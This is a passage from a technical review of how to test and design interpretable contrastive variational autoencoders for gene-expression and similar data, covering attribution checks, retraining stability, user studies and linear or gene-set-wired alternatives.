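| One noise image, straight line | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.53 |
| Average over 16 noise images, straight lines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.40 |

The deletion and insertion tests filled missing pixels with the dataset's average colour. Random noise averages to mid-grey, which is much closer to that colour than black is, so the tests may favour methods that start from noise over those that start from a black image. The generative methods' paths also start from noise, so this possible bias doesn't explain their poor results.

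Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, did badly here too. Its highest-scoring pixel fell on the object 84 per cent of the time, but its maps for different classes had a similarity of 0.98, so they barely depended on which class the user asked about.

Kavak and Wachinger tested only image classifiers and left out methods whose paths run through a VAE's latent space. Random noise is also a poor baseline for gene counts. The benefit of averaging over many baselines, which for a cVAE would be individual controls, could plausibly carry over if it comes from not relying on one arbitrary reference, as it seems to with images. The use of matched controls also carries over. Before crediting an attribution method with finding the genes behind a cluster, a user could rank the genes by how much their measured activity differs between the cluster and the controls. If the attribution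 method gives the same ranking, it has added little.

### Do explanations survive retraining?

There seem to be no published measurements of how well lists of top features agree across retrained cVAEs. The nearest evidence on gene data is *Compressing gene expression data using multiple latent space dimensionalities*, which retrained several compression methods on tumour samples. PCA and two other linear methods were highly stable across runs. VAEs were largely stable, though somewhat less so at larger latent sizes, and another type of autoencoder was unstable. But the comparison used the linear combinations of components that matched best between runs, so it can't show that individual latent variables reappeared in each run. It also compared the models' weights rather than explanations of the models.

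Researchers have tested whether individual features recur across training runs in sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They usually pair the features from two runs one to one and count the pairs whose weights have a cosine similarity above 0.7. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), an autoencoder with 15 features kept an average of 93 per cent of them across five runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 92 per cent of features in a model with 512 features, but only 55 per cent in one with 32,768.

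Although a cVAE with ten salient variables is small, its individual variables could well be less stable than those of a sparse model, because sparsity favors particular axes and the standard cVAE prior doesn't. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that unstable features rarely reappeared in another run, but the space they spanned together did. This subspace result probably transfers better to cVAEs, and the identifiability theory for cVAEs would predict the same for the salient block.

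Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, tested explanations directly, using supervised networks. Their main example was P-NET, which predicts metastasis from the mutations of 1,013 prostate cancer patients and whose hidden units represent genes and pathways. When they retrained it 50 times, accuracy barely changed and many importance scores were stable, but in two layers the pathway ranked first in the published model typically ranked second. In another model, DTox, the correlation between the scores of two runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98. Of the 25 such models they reviewed, they found only one that its developers had trained repeatedly.

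Importance scores can be stable across runs and still be wrong. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny shuffled the patients' labels, P-NET could no longer predict anything, but its importance scores were still consistent from run to run and correlated with the real ones at 0.48. Well-connected units scored highly whatever the data were. After the shuffled-label scores were subtracted from the real ones, AR, the gene for the androgen receptor, still had a high score, as expected in prostate cancer, but the score for TP53, a gene involved in many cancers, fell below zero.

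The researchers also trained P-NET on four different cancers. Between cancers, the raw scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83, and the corrected scores had correlations of −0.02 to 0.47. They see this drop as a sign that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. Some of it could also be noise, because subtracting one noisy score from another makes the corrected scores less reliable. A standard cVAE has no built-in pathways, but highly variable genes could score well in any comparison, as well-connected units do in P-NET.

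Broader summaries may be more stable than scores for single features. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that saliency maps can vary with the random seed, but finds that its correlations between scores for whole image regions hardly changed. The equivalent for genes would be to add up scores by pathway. Explanations also depend on the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

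*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) combines several of these tests in one protocol for neural networks that plan delivery routes. Linear probes test whether the latent representation contains a constraint, such as a vehicle's capacity. Interventions push the representation along a direction to test whether the matching concept changes as predicted. The protocol also repeats the attributions on models trained from different seeds and on a copy with random weights. Concepts responded correctly to the interventions in all six models, but the success rate for individual directions was only 48 to 59 per cent. In one design, single directions predicted some constraints poorly, while small sets of directions did nearly as well as small sets in the best design. Similarly, a search for a single cVAE variable that tracks severity might fail even if the salient block as a whole contains information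 about severity.

### Planted patterns, and the two sides of the model

The experiment with simulated brains tested whether a cVAE's decoder could reproduce planted differences, not whether attribution could find them. *siVAE* (Choi, Li and Quon, 2023) comes closer to testing attribution, but it uses an ordinary, non-contrastive VAE that also learns a table of gene loadings. Its simulation had 5,000 cells, with five groups of 50 connected genes and another 50 unconnected genes. The loadings placed most genes in each group together and put the unconnected genes near zero. But these loadings are part of the model, so this wasn't a test of post-hoc explanation either.

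Choi and colleagues then compared explanations of a model trained on 177,376 fetal liver cells. The built-in loadings had a median rank correlation of 0.98 with DeepLIFT, an attribution method. Gene Relevance, a method designed for single-cell data, was consistent across its own settings (0.84) but had almost no correlation with the neural attribution methods (0.11). They treated the attribution methods as the gold standard and concluded that Gene Relevance was less accurate. However, this comparison had no known answer to check against, so it shows only which methods agree.

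Their most important finding for cVAE users is that attributions from the encoder strongly disagreed with those from the decoder. They recommend using the decoder. That may go too far, because the two can disagree when both are right. Suppose a salient variable s with variance 1 raises gene 1 by 1 per unit and gene 2 by 2 per unit. Gene 2 is much noisier, with a noise variance of 4, compared with 0.1 for gene 1. The best estimate of s from the two genes is

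ŝ = 0.83x₁ + 0.04x₂

The decoder, like a pattern, ranks gene 2 first because s affects that gene more, while the encoder, like a filter, ranks gene 1 first because that gene predicts s better.

It is fairer to compare the decoder's weights with each gene's covariance with ŝ. The covariance is 1 for gene 1 and 2 for gene 2, exactly matching the weights. For a nonlinear decoder, each gene's covariance with the encoded s equals the decoder's average slope for that gene if the encoder returns the true average of s for each sample, the model fits the data, and s follows its bell-curve prior independently of *z*. A large mismatch means at least one of these conditions has failed.

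### Can people use the latent variables?

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, showed participants two images, or two curves, and gave them a slider for each latent variable of a generative model. They asked participants to move the sliders until the first image or curve matched the second closely enough. Someone who understands what each slider does should succeed faster and more often.

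For two artificial datasets, Ross and colleagues could include a perfectly readable model in which each slider controlled one true factor, such as size or position. They recruited 15 people online for each dataset, and everyone tried all three models. On handwritten digits, which have no known true factors, separate groups of 15 each used one model. These are the average shares of tasks that people completed, with five latent variables in every model:

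| Model | Simple shapes | Curves | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| β-TCVAE (disentangled) | – | – | 62% |
| β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | – | – | 73% |
| True factors | 75% | 83% | – |

On the digits, the ordinary VAE was hardly better than the autoencoder. The digit results exclude participants who failed every task, which probably makes the harder models look better than they are. For a larger autoencoder with ten latent variables, this rule excluded more than half the participants.

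Ross and colleagues also tested the usual way of presenting latent variables, as rows of images from a sweep or as sets of typical examples. Participants had to say whether a hidden variable was low, medium or high in a new image. Their scores did not separate the readable models from the unreadable ones. With typical examples of the curves, they scored higher on the autoencoder (81 per cent) than on the true factors (65 per cent). Participants who thought aloud said they were only matching pictures by eye. Readers may therefore find a published sweep clear without having understood the variable.

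The study did not include contrastive models. Its results for the VAE should carry over to a cVAE's salient variables if they depend on how the latent variables are arranged, since both models use the same kind of prior. The better scores of the β-TCVAE may not apply, because Abid and Zou's extra penalty separates *s* from *z* but not the salient variables from one another. Gene data pose a further problem because nobody can compare two lists of 2,000 counts at a glance. Someone who has mastered the sliders understands the model, but the model may still be wrong about the disease.

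Later user studies mostly rely on participants' opinions. In *GANravel* (2023), participants used a tool to refine directions in an image generator and rated how well they had separated one visual change from another. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) asked 21 to 23 people per study which explanation of an image they preferred, which concepts were relevant and how well a description fitted. These ratings measure whether people find an explanation convincing, as they can with guided backpropagation, but not whether it is accurate.

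It is also unclear whether disentangled models are easier to explain by attribution. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) found a positive relationship in product recommendation systems, but Crabbé and van der Schaar found no such benefit with images.

### A testing protocol for a cVAE

Suppose a researcher has measured 2,000 genes in 1,000 patients and 1,000 controls, and one cluster of patients in the salient space looks like a disease subtype. The researcher wants to test the claim that 50 listed genes distinguish this cluster from the controls. Nobody has validated the following procedure as a whole, and its numbers are reasonable choices, not established thresholds.

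1. Fix the group. Record which patients are in the cluster and use the same patients in every later run, because a new run may draw the clusters differently.
2. Retrain the model from ten random seeds at each of three salient sizes, such as 2, 5 and 10. In each run, find the direction from the controls to the group and list the top 50 genes by integrated gradients, with individual controls as baselines. Two random lists would share only 50 × 50/2,000 = 1.25 genes on average. If the list changes as the salient block grows, suspect leakage, which rose with size in Lopez and colleagues' simulations.
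3. Create a null case. Split the controls at random into a false target and a false background, and repeat the whole analysis, including the clustering. There is no disease to find, but the software will still return a cluster and 50 genes. Do this for 20 different splits. Each half has only 500 people, so use 500 patients and 500 controls in the real runs for this comparison.
4. Compare each gene's real score with the highest score of any gene in each null run. If the gene beats all 20, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 21, even allowing for all 2,000 genes.
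5. Give the salient encoder random weights and list the top genes again. Genes that stay on the list probably owe their place to high counts.
6. Plant a signal. In a false target made from controls, choose 20 genes and halve their activity in a third of the samples. With RNA counts, keeping each counted molecule with a probability of one half does this and preserves realistic noise. See how many of the 20 genes the explanation finds, then weaken the change until it fails. Plant another change in both halves of the data as well, and check that those genes stay off the list.
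7. Compare the two sides of the model. For each gene, calculate its covariance with the encoded salient values along the chosen direction, and the decoder's average slope in that direction. They should roughly agree.

Shuffling the patient and control labels also gives a null case, and it uses every sample. Unlike splitting the controls, though, it puts disease variation in both datasets. That variation can reappear in the salient variables, so real disease genes may turn up in the null lists.

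The planted signal gives an estimate of the smallest effect the analysis could have detected. This estimate is probably optimistic, because real diseases change genes in correlated and uneven ways that are harder to recover than a uniform halving.

Results for four invented genes show how the checks work together:

| Gene | In the top 50, real runs (of 30) | In the top 50, null runs (of 20) | Decoder's average slope | Likely explanation |
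|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 0 | Large | Part of the target-specific pattern |
| B | 30 | 16 | Large | Scores highly in any comparison, perhaps because it varies a lot |
| C | 28 | 1 | Near zero | The encoder may use it to cancel noise in other genes |
| D | 9 | 0 | Moderate | Depends on the seed or the salient size |

Gene D may still be a real lead. When several genes carry the same information, each run may rely on a different one. Adding up the scores by pathway and comparing the runs again would show whether this happened.

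## Can a contrastive model be built so that its latent variables are readable?

Researchers have built contrastive models whose latent variables a user can read directly, but nearly all of them are linear. Most designs that keep more of a neural network's flexibility handle only a single dataset, with no background to subtract. Each design relies on an assumption about the data to make its latent variables readable, and that assumption also determines what the model can miss.

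### Linear models with a probability distribution

Contrastive PCA returns directions but doesn't describe how the data arise, so it can't generate new samples or show how uncertain a loading is. Li, Jones and Engelhardt (2021), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, add a probability model in which every sample is x = Wu + ε. The columns of W hold the loadings, u is a short list of latent variables with the standard bell curve as their prior, and ε is noise with variance σ². The method looks for the W and σ² that maximise

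p(target data | W, σ²) / p^γ

A good W makes the target data probable and the background data improbable, and γ sets the weight of the background data. The solution spans the same subspace as contrastive PCA with α = γm/n, where n and m are the numbers of target and background samples. The solution does not determine the rotation of W's columns, so a user who wants to interpret them individually has to choose a rotation, for example by using contrastive PCA's eigenvectors.

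A solution exists only if α is below 1. This limit makes α easier to tune than in contrastive PCA, which accepted values as high as 241 on one of Li and colleagues' datasets. But it also rules out 1.7, the value at which contrastive PCA picked out facial expressions in de Oliveira and colleagues' photographs.

Known groups separated about equally well with or without the probability model. On protein data from mice, the best silhouette scores were 0.404 for the new method and 0.425 for contrastive PCA. On cells from a leukaemia patient before and after a transplant, the best scores were 0.23 for the new method and 0.20 for contrastive PCA. Abid and Zou's cVAE scored 0.227 on similar leukaemia data. Li and colleagues report the maximum over many values of γ, so the linear scores are best cases, but they provide no evidence that the leukaemia data needed a neural network.

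Jones, Townes and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive latent variable modeling with application to case-control sequencing experiments*, adapt Severson and colleagues' linear model to RNA counts:

background: y ~ Poisson(a · δ · Sz)

target: x ~ Poisson(a · (Sz + Wt))

Here z and t are the shared and salient variables, S and W hold their loadings, and *a* adjusts for each cell's total count. The factor δ, one number per gene, lets a gene's average activity differ between the datasets. No loading or latent value can be negative, so each column of W lists the genes whose activity rises with one salient variable. Rotating the latent space would usually make some loadings negative, so the axes are less arbitrary than in a Gaussian model.

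The drawback of non-negative loadings is that a salient variable can't lower a gene's activity. If a drug switches a gene off in some cells, the model may need another salient variable to raise the gene's activity in the rest. A variant allows negative loadings by exponentiating the weighted sum. A loading of 0.69 then means that a one-unit increase in the latent variable doubles the expected count, whether from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200.

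One target dataset contained immune cells in which the researchers had disabled the gene HIF1A, with untreated cells as the background. The correlation between two other genes, LYZ2 and CCL4, was 0.12 in the background and 0.74 in the target. A standard gene-by-gene test flagged only CCL4, whose average expression had changed, but both genes had large loadings on one of the model's components.

An analyst can also test a whole gene set by refitting the model with the set's salient loadings fixed at zero and measuring how far the evidence lower bound falls. On cells treated with idasanutlin, the p53 pathway ranked second among 50 standard gene sets, so the test pointed to the drug's mechanism without the separate tool that Weinberger had needed. These scores need to be compared with scores from shuffled data, because a related test for any difference between target and background gave mostly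 positive scores even when the two labels were shuffled.

Readable loadings can still have more than one explanation. Jones and colleagues compared coronary artery tissue from donors with and without heart disease. The top genes on one salient component were SFTPB, SFTPA2, SFTPC and SFTPA1, which encode surfactant proteins. The researchers connect these genes to oxygen delivery in the heart and lungs. But surfactant comes mainly from the lung, so traces of lung tissue in some samples could also have produced these loadings.

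### A neural encoder with a linear decoder

The linearly decoded variational autoencoder (LDVAE) keeps a neural encoder but replaces the neural decoder with a table of weights. Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues built it from scVI, a VAE for single-cell data, in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders* (2020). They fitted a model with 20 latent variables to 125,775 cells from mouse embryos. One variable had large weights on Pou5f1 and Tdgf1, which are important in early embryonic tissue, and another had large weights on the beta-globin genes of red blood cells.

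The table covers only the decoder, so it doesn't show which genes the encoder used to estimate each variable. The decoder also determines how complicated the patterns in the model can be, so a neural encoder doesn't let it represent more complicated ones. An ordinary VAE reconstructed the data more accurately, but Svensson and colleagues accept the lower accuracy because their model is easier to read. In another version, the latent values are positive and add up to 1, so each cell is a mixture of typical cells. This version is even easier to read, but its reconstruction error is higher still.

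LDVAE handles a single dataset. A cVAE with a linear decoder like LDVAE's would essentially be Severson and colleagues' linear model with a neural network to estimate the latent variables and possibly a different noise distribution. It could be practical for very large datasets, since LDVAE took less than an hour on nearly two million cells, but it couldn't represent the nonlinear effects that a cVAE with a nonlinear decoder can.

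### Decoders wired to known gene sets

A biologist reading a table of weights still has to work out what the top genes have in common. In *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity*, Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues (2021) name the latent variables in advance. Each variable stands for a gene set, such as interferon signalling, taken from a database. The linear decoder connects each variable only to the genes in its set. The weights cannot be negative, so a higher value of a variable always means more activity.

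Restricting each latent variable to its own gene set also helps to fix the axes of the latent space, because rotating them would connect variables to genes outside their sets, unless the sets were nearly identical.

In a test on blood cells, the variable for interferon signalling separated cells treated with interferon from untreated ones. The model also detected a change in the breakdown of the amino acid tryptophan that a standard gene-set test missed. When the researchers left one type of treated cell out of training, an average of 72 per cent of the top 50 gene sets for that cell type matched those from the full model. The wired designs performed slightly worse than an unrestricted VAE.

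The names are only as reliable as the database's gene sets, which may be incomplete or come from a different tissue. Training can't correct them because the connections between latent variables and genes are fixed. When several sets overlap, training may pick one arbitrarily, so Seninge and colleagues randomly switch latent variables off during training to encourage the model to use them all. They also add up to 16 unnamed variables for whatever the sets don't cover. A new disease mechanism could easily end up in these variables, where it would have no label.

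A model's wiring can also bias results toward well-connected units, as it did in P-NET. VEGA seems less sensitive to the size of a gene set than the standard test, but a run with shuffled labels would be a stronger check.

VEGA, which is not contrastive, trains on treated and control cells together and then estimates how often a treated cell has a higher value for a gene set than a control cell. Suppose the value is 2 in half the treated cells, −2 in the other half and 0 in every control cell. A treated cell then has the higher value exactly half the time, so the comparison finds no difference, although a cVAE is meant to find this kind of variation.

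### A second embedding for the genes

siVAE, the model Choi and colleagues used in their comparison of attribution methods, produces loadings without making the decoder linear. One encoder takes a cell's activity across all genes and returns the cell's latent position, z. Another takes a gene's activity across all cells and returns a position for the gene, v. Two neural decoders transform these positions, and the inner product of the results predicts the gene's activity in that cell.

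Nothing so far makes v readable, so the training objective includes a small penalty:

0.05 × ½(x − v · z)²

This encourages the dot product of a cell's position z and a gene's position v to approximate the data as well. For a cell at z = (2, 0) and a gene at v = (0.5, 0.3), the dot product is 1. The entries of v then work much like PCA loadings.

Choi and colleagues tested how well cell positions in a two-dimensional latent space separated 40 cell types in the fetal liver data. siVAE was about as accurate as an ordinary VAE, and LDVAE was significantly less accurate. Removing the penalty that makes siVAE readable improved its accuracy slightly. A siVAE with linear decoders was less accurate than the standard one but more accurate than LDVAE, so nonlinearity explains only part of the gap between siVAE and LDVAE.

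Restricting linear models to two dimensions probably makes them look worse than they need to, because a linear model can use more dimensions and still have a readable table. In another test, Choi and colleagues gave siVAE 64 dimensions and predicted each gene's activity from the 20 nearest neighbours each method identified. LDVAE's neighbours explained 77.2 per cent of the variance, compared with a median of 79.9 per cent for most other methods. The gap in this test is small, although the two tests measure different things.

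siVAE is also faster than explaining a VAE afterwards. Training on 1.3 million brain cells and 27,998 genes took 2.5 days, about half as long as training a VAE and running the fastest attribution method. Its loadings agreed less closely with attribution methods in general than with DeepLIFT: the median rank correlation across three methods was 0.73.

The loadings still summarise a nonlinear model with one number per gene and dimension, so they can't show an effect that differs between patients. The published model also isn't contrastive. To study dementia, the researchers trained a separate model for each donor and compared the models afterwards. In one type of brain cell, the gene UBB had an average of 10 links to other genes in donors without dementia and 3 in donors with it. The researchers say the method can extend to other VAEs. A contrastive version could give each gene one position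 for the salient variables and another for the background variables.

### Latent variables tied to measurements

If a researcher has already measured something important, the model can reserve a latent variable for it. *Partitioning variability in animal behavioral videos using semi-supervised variational autoencoders* (Whiteway, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) does this with videos of mice. Tracking software first recorded the position of each paw. The paper's model, the PS-VAE, has one latent variable for each coordinate and predicts the coordinate as a linear function of that variable alone, which gives the variable a fixed meaning. Additional unlabelled variables capture the rest of the video.

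The tied variables explained 85 per cent of the variance in paw position. A linear regression on an ordinary VAE's latent variables explained 55 per cent, but a neural network given the same variables reached 83 per cent. The VAE had therefore captured most of the information, but in a form that was harder to read. In a video of a mouse's face, the PS-VAE explained 71 per cent of the variance in the pupil measurements. The VAE's latent variables explained only 27 per cent with a linear regression and 31 per cent with a neural network. They contained little information about the pupil, which covers very few pixels.

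Researchers still have to interpret the unlabelled variables by eye. Whiteway and colleagues swept them and identified one as jaw position and another as the shape of the left paw. A third seemed to follow the elbows, and a fourth was almost an exact copy of the third.

*scCBGM* (2026) similarly divides the description of a cell into named concepts and unknown factors. It penalises covariance between the two and gives a proof that, in its architecture, this penalty encourages them to separate. A cVAE could tie one salient variable to a symptom score in the same way, though the variable would also pick up anything correlated with the symptoms, such as medication.

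### Readable features first, contrast afterwards

Another option is to put the nonlinearity into the input features and keep the contrastive step linear. Fujiwara, Zhao and colleagues (2020) do this in *Network Comparison with Interpretable Contrastive Network Representation Learning*. They describe each node in a network with simple measures, such as its number of links or the average importance of its neighbours, and then run contrastive PCA on these measures. Each loading therefore corresponds to a quantity that can be described plainly.

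In one example, the target was a social network of 62 dolphins and the background was a karate club with 34 members. The average eigenvector centrality of a dolphin's neighbours had the largest loading on the first component, 0.80. This measure is high when the neighbours have links to other well-connected dolphins. When Fujiwara and colleagues coloured the nodes by it, the colours separated two communities of dolphins but showed no such clear division in the karate club. A related measure, the neighbours' average PageRank, had a loading of −0.35, which may only cancel variation the two measures share.

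Suitable features can also reveal a pattern that the covariance misses. Suppose two genes are independent in the background and each follows a standard normal distribution. In the target, the second gene has the same value as the first in half the patients and the opposite value in the rest. Both datasets then have the same variances and a covariance of zero, so contrastive PCA finds no difference. If we add the product of the two genes as a feature, its variance is 1 in the background and 3 in the target, and contrastive PCA with α = 1 selects it. The loading also has a clear meaning, which is that patients differ in whether the genes move together or in opposite directions. However, it is hard to know which products to add, since 2,000 genes have almost two million pairs.

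### Which designs compare two datasets?

| Design | What a user can read | Published contrastive form |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic contrastive PCA | Loadings, once the rotation is fixed | Yes |
| Contrastive Poisson model | Loadings for salient and shared variables | Yes |
| LDVAE | Decoder weights | Not in the original; Severson and colleagues' linear model is close |
| VEGA | Named gene sets and the weights within them | No; compares conditions after training |
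| siVAE | Approximate loadings | No; compares separately trained models |
| PS-VAE | Variables tied to measurements | No |
| Network comparison | Loadings on simple network measures | Yes, for networks |

The 2026 model *CASL-VAE* is the clearest recent attempt to make a contrastive VAE readable by design. Its developers describe it as interpretable without later analysis because a user can read each target sample's subtype directly. Identifying which brain regions define a subtype still takes another step, such as comparing patients with their model-generated counterparts. No published contrastive VAE appears to combine a nonlinear decoder with siVAE's loadings or VEGA's named gene sets.

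### Should the model be interpretable by design?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for using interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a model exactly could replace it, so an explanation that can't replace the model must be inaccurate somewhere. Faremi, Visentin and Longo (2026), in *Interpretable EEG Microstate Discovery via Variational Deep Embedding*, draw on Rudin's distinction and object that SHAP and similar methods aren't guaranteed to reflect how the model produces its output. The impossibility theorems for feature attribution support this concern.

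The usual reply is that a constrained model may miss the pattern the cVAE was chosen to find. A linear model of the two genes above would have a perfectly readable table but would detect no difference between patients and controls. Rudin's argument was mainly about prediction, where researchers can check whether the interpretable model is just as accurate. They can rarely make such a check in contrastive analysis, because nobody knows the true subtypes.

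siVAE separated cell types better than its own linear version, but in Fischer and colleagues' comparison across 60 tissues, linear models reconstructed held-out cells about as well as neural ones. The pupil experiment shows that a flexible model can miss something important that accounts for little of the total variance. None of these three comparisons used a contrastive model, so they can't show how often a cVAE finds a real disease pattern that a linear method would miss.

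What counts as interpretable by design is also debatable. Faremi and colleagues include VAE decoders, because a decoder turns a latent value into something a person can inspect. Their own model decodes the centre of each cluster into a map of electrical activity on the scalp, which a specialist can compare with known patterns. Every cVAE is interpretable by this standard, but a picture of one point in latent space doesn't show what an axis means, and many of the difficulties with latent sweeps would remain.

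### Readable variables can still contain leakage

A readable decoder doesn't make up for a poor background dataset. Suppose gene 1 depends on age and gene 2 on the disease, and the patients vary more in age than the controls do. Gene 1 has a variance of 9 in patients and 4 in controls, while gene 2 has variances of 4 and 1. In Severson and colleagues' linear model, the salient loadings have to account for the differences in variance, 5 and 3. With one salient variable for each gene, the loadings are the square roots of these differences, 2.24 for gene 1 and 1.73 for gene 2, so the age gene has the larger loading. The loadings are accurate, but a reader who takes them for a list of disease genes will be wrong. Controls with the same spread of ages as the patients would solve the problem.

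Whiteway and colleagues found leakage when they trained a PS-VAE on four recording sessions that differed in lighting, equipment and the animals' appearance. The unlabelled variables were supposed to describe behaviour, but a classifier could use them to identify the session 100 per cent of the time. The classifier's accuracy from the tracked positions alone was 22 per cent, where chance was 25 per cent. The researchers then added a separate block of latent variables for differences between sessions and trained it with the session labels. Accuracy from the unlabelled behavioural variables fell to 27 per cent. The tied variables were already readable before this change, so the improvement came from the extra block and the labels.

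*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* suggests constraining contrastive models with prior knowledge or repeated measurements over time. For example, scans of the same people at several ages could help separate ordinary ageing from disease.

Readable loadings make some leakage easier to notice. If the gene with the largest loading on a salient variable is XIST, which is normally active only in cells with more than one X chromosome, sex has probably leaked into the salient variables. Medication and differences between hospitals may not leave such an obvious marker.
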